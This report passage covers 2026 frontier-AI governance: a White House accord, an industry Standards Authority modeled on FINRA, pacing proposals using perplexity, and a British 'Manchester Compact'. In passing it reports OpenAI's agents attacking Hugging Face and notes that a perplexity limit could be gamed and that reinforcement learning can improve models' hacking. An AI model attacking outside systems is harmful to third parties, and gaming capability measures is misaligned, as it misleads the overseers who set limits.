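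The critics wanted outsiders to have power over the companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make such decisions in private, and asks for a representative, transparent and accountable system.

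An earlier episode lends some support to the complaint about secrecy. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies had gone to Washington to review a draft of the government's unpublished framework for vetting models. The companies could therefore comment on how the government would test their own models, but people those models might harm could not read the draft.

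The accord's independent board committee is the part most like OpenAI's old board. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive and still lost their dispute with him. The committee only reviews reports, so it has less power than they had, though it might do better if it published its reasons. The accord also did not replace listening to staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

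### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further than the accord by creating their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised AI equivalent in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for it in July. The administration was also considering such a watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

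FINRA is a private organisation that brokers fund and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that the industry's own bodies write rules, inspect firms and can expel them, while the SEC reviews the rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. The law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business.

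The companies had wanted federal oversight too. Li's (李) *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure of a draft executive order to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been talking before Amodei's essay appeared. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the authority, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

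The table compares the plan with the model and with the two other arrangements of that autumn:

| | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What happens to a company that breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | An industry body, with review by the SEC | FINRA's inspectors, with the SEC above them | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Standards Authority (planned) | A body set up by three AI companies | Outside auditors whom the authority certifies, and possibly the authority itself | Not yet decided in September |
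| White House accord | Each company, within broad terms | Outside auditors and a committee of the company's board | No penalty announced |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Evaluators whom the company admits | The evaluators can report it |

Li reports that the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and specify how companies should fulfil their existing promises. The organisers had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, which could duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's testing centre. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first, though the authority would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation.

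Those reportedly considered for its leadership included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

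The group is fairly diverse by gender, ethnicity and political party, but all six built their careers in American government, technology or research, and none is there to speak for workers, ordinary users or people in other countries. Two have potential conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the authority could certify Barnes's organisation as an evaluator. Both are also among the people best qualified for the work, and in a small field such people often have conflicts.

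One argument for self-regulation is speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges the complaint that self-regulatory bodies are opaque and unaccountable, but argues that one may suit AI because federal rulemaking is slow. Another argument is independence from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern easy to understand, since an official who can withhold approval from a model can also use that power in an unrelated dispute.

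Opponents doubt that companies will regulate themselves. Stan notes that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Li reports fears that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by founding another organisation.

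The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement, which matters most. The authority may write excellent standards, but no government regulator like the SEC would back it, and a company that left could carry on releasing models. Government backing would also reduce the risk that rivals break competition law by agreeing to slow down. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need the government's support.

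### Proposals for limits and a compact

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and set a pace for frontier AI development. Anthropic has started to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. The proposal is more demanding than the accord, but a company's chief executive still wrote the first draft, and Trump has opposed federal legislation.

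On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in stages, and a company could pass each stage only after showing its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's wish to slow down alongside Amodei's plan, and the two have much in common.

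A limit of this kind needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n words that came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave four successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if it were choosing among nearly three equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that companies can calculate on the same text with little computation.

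Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. This public argument between rivals was useful, but it involved two companies debating a measure that would determine how much risk everyone else runs.

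Governments have begun to ask for a part in the decision. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22. On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said in the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

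The main argument for such a compact is that only governments can require the same thing of companies in several countries. It would still leave out most smaller countries unless Britain found them a place in the talks. American support is also uncertain. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but three days after the White House accord, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

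Britain has so far relied on persuasion at home as well. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill. Until either the principles or a bill gives the institute a right of access, a developer can refuse to let it test a model before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September.
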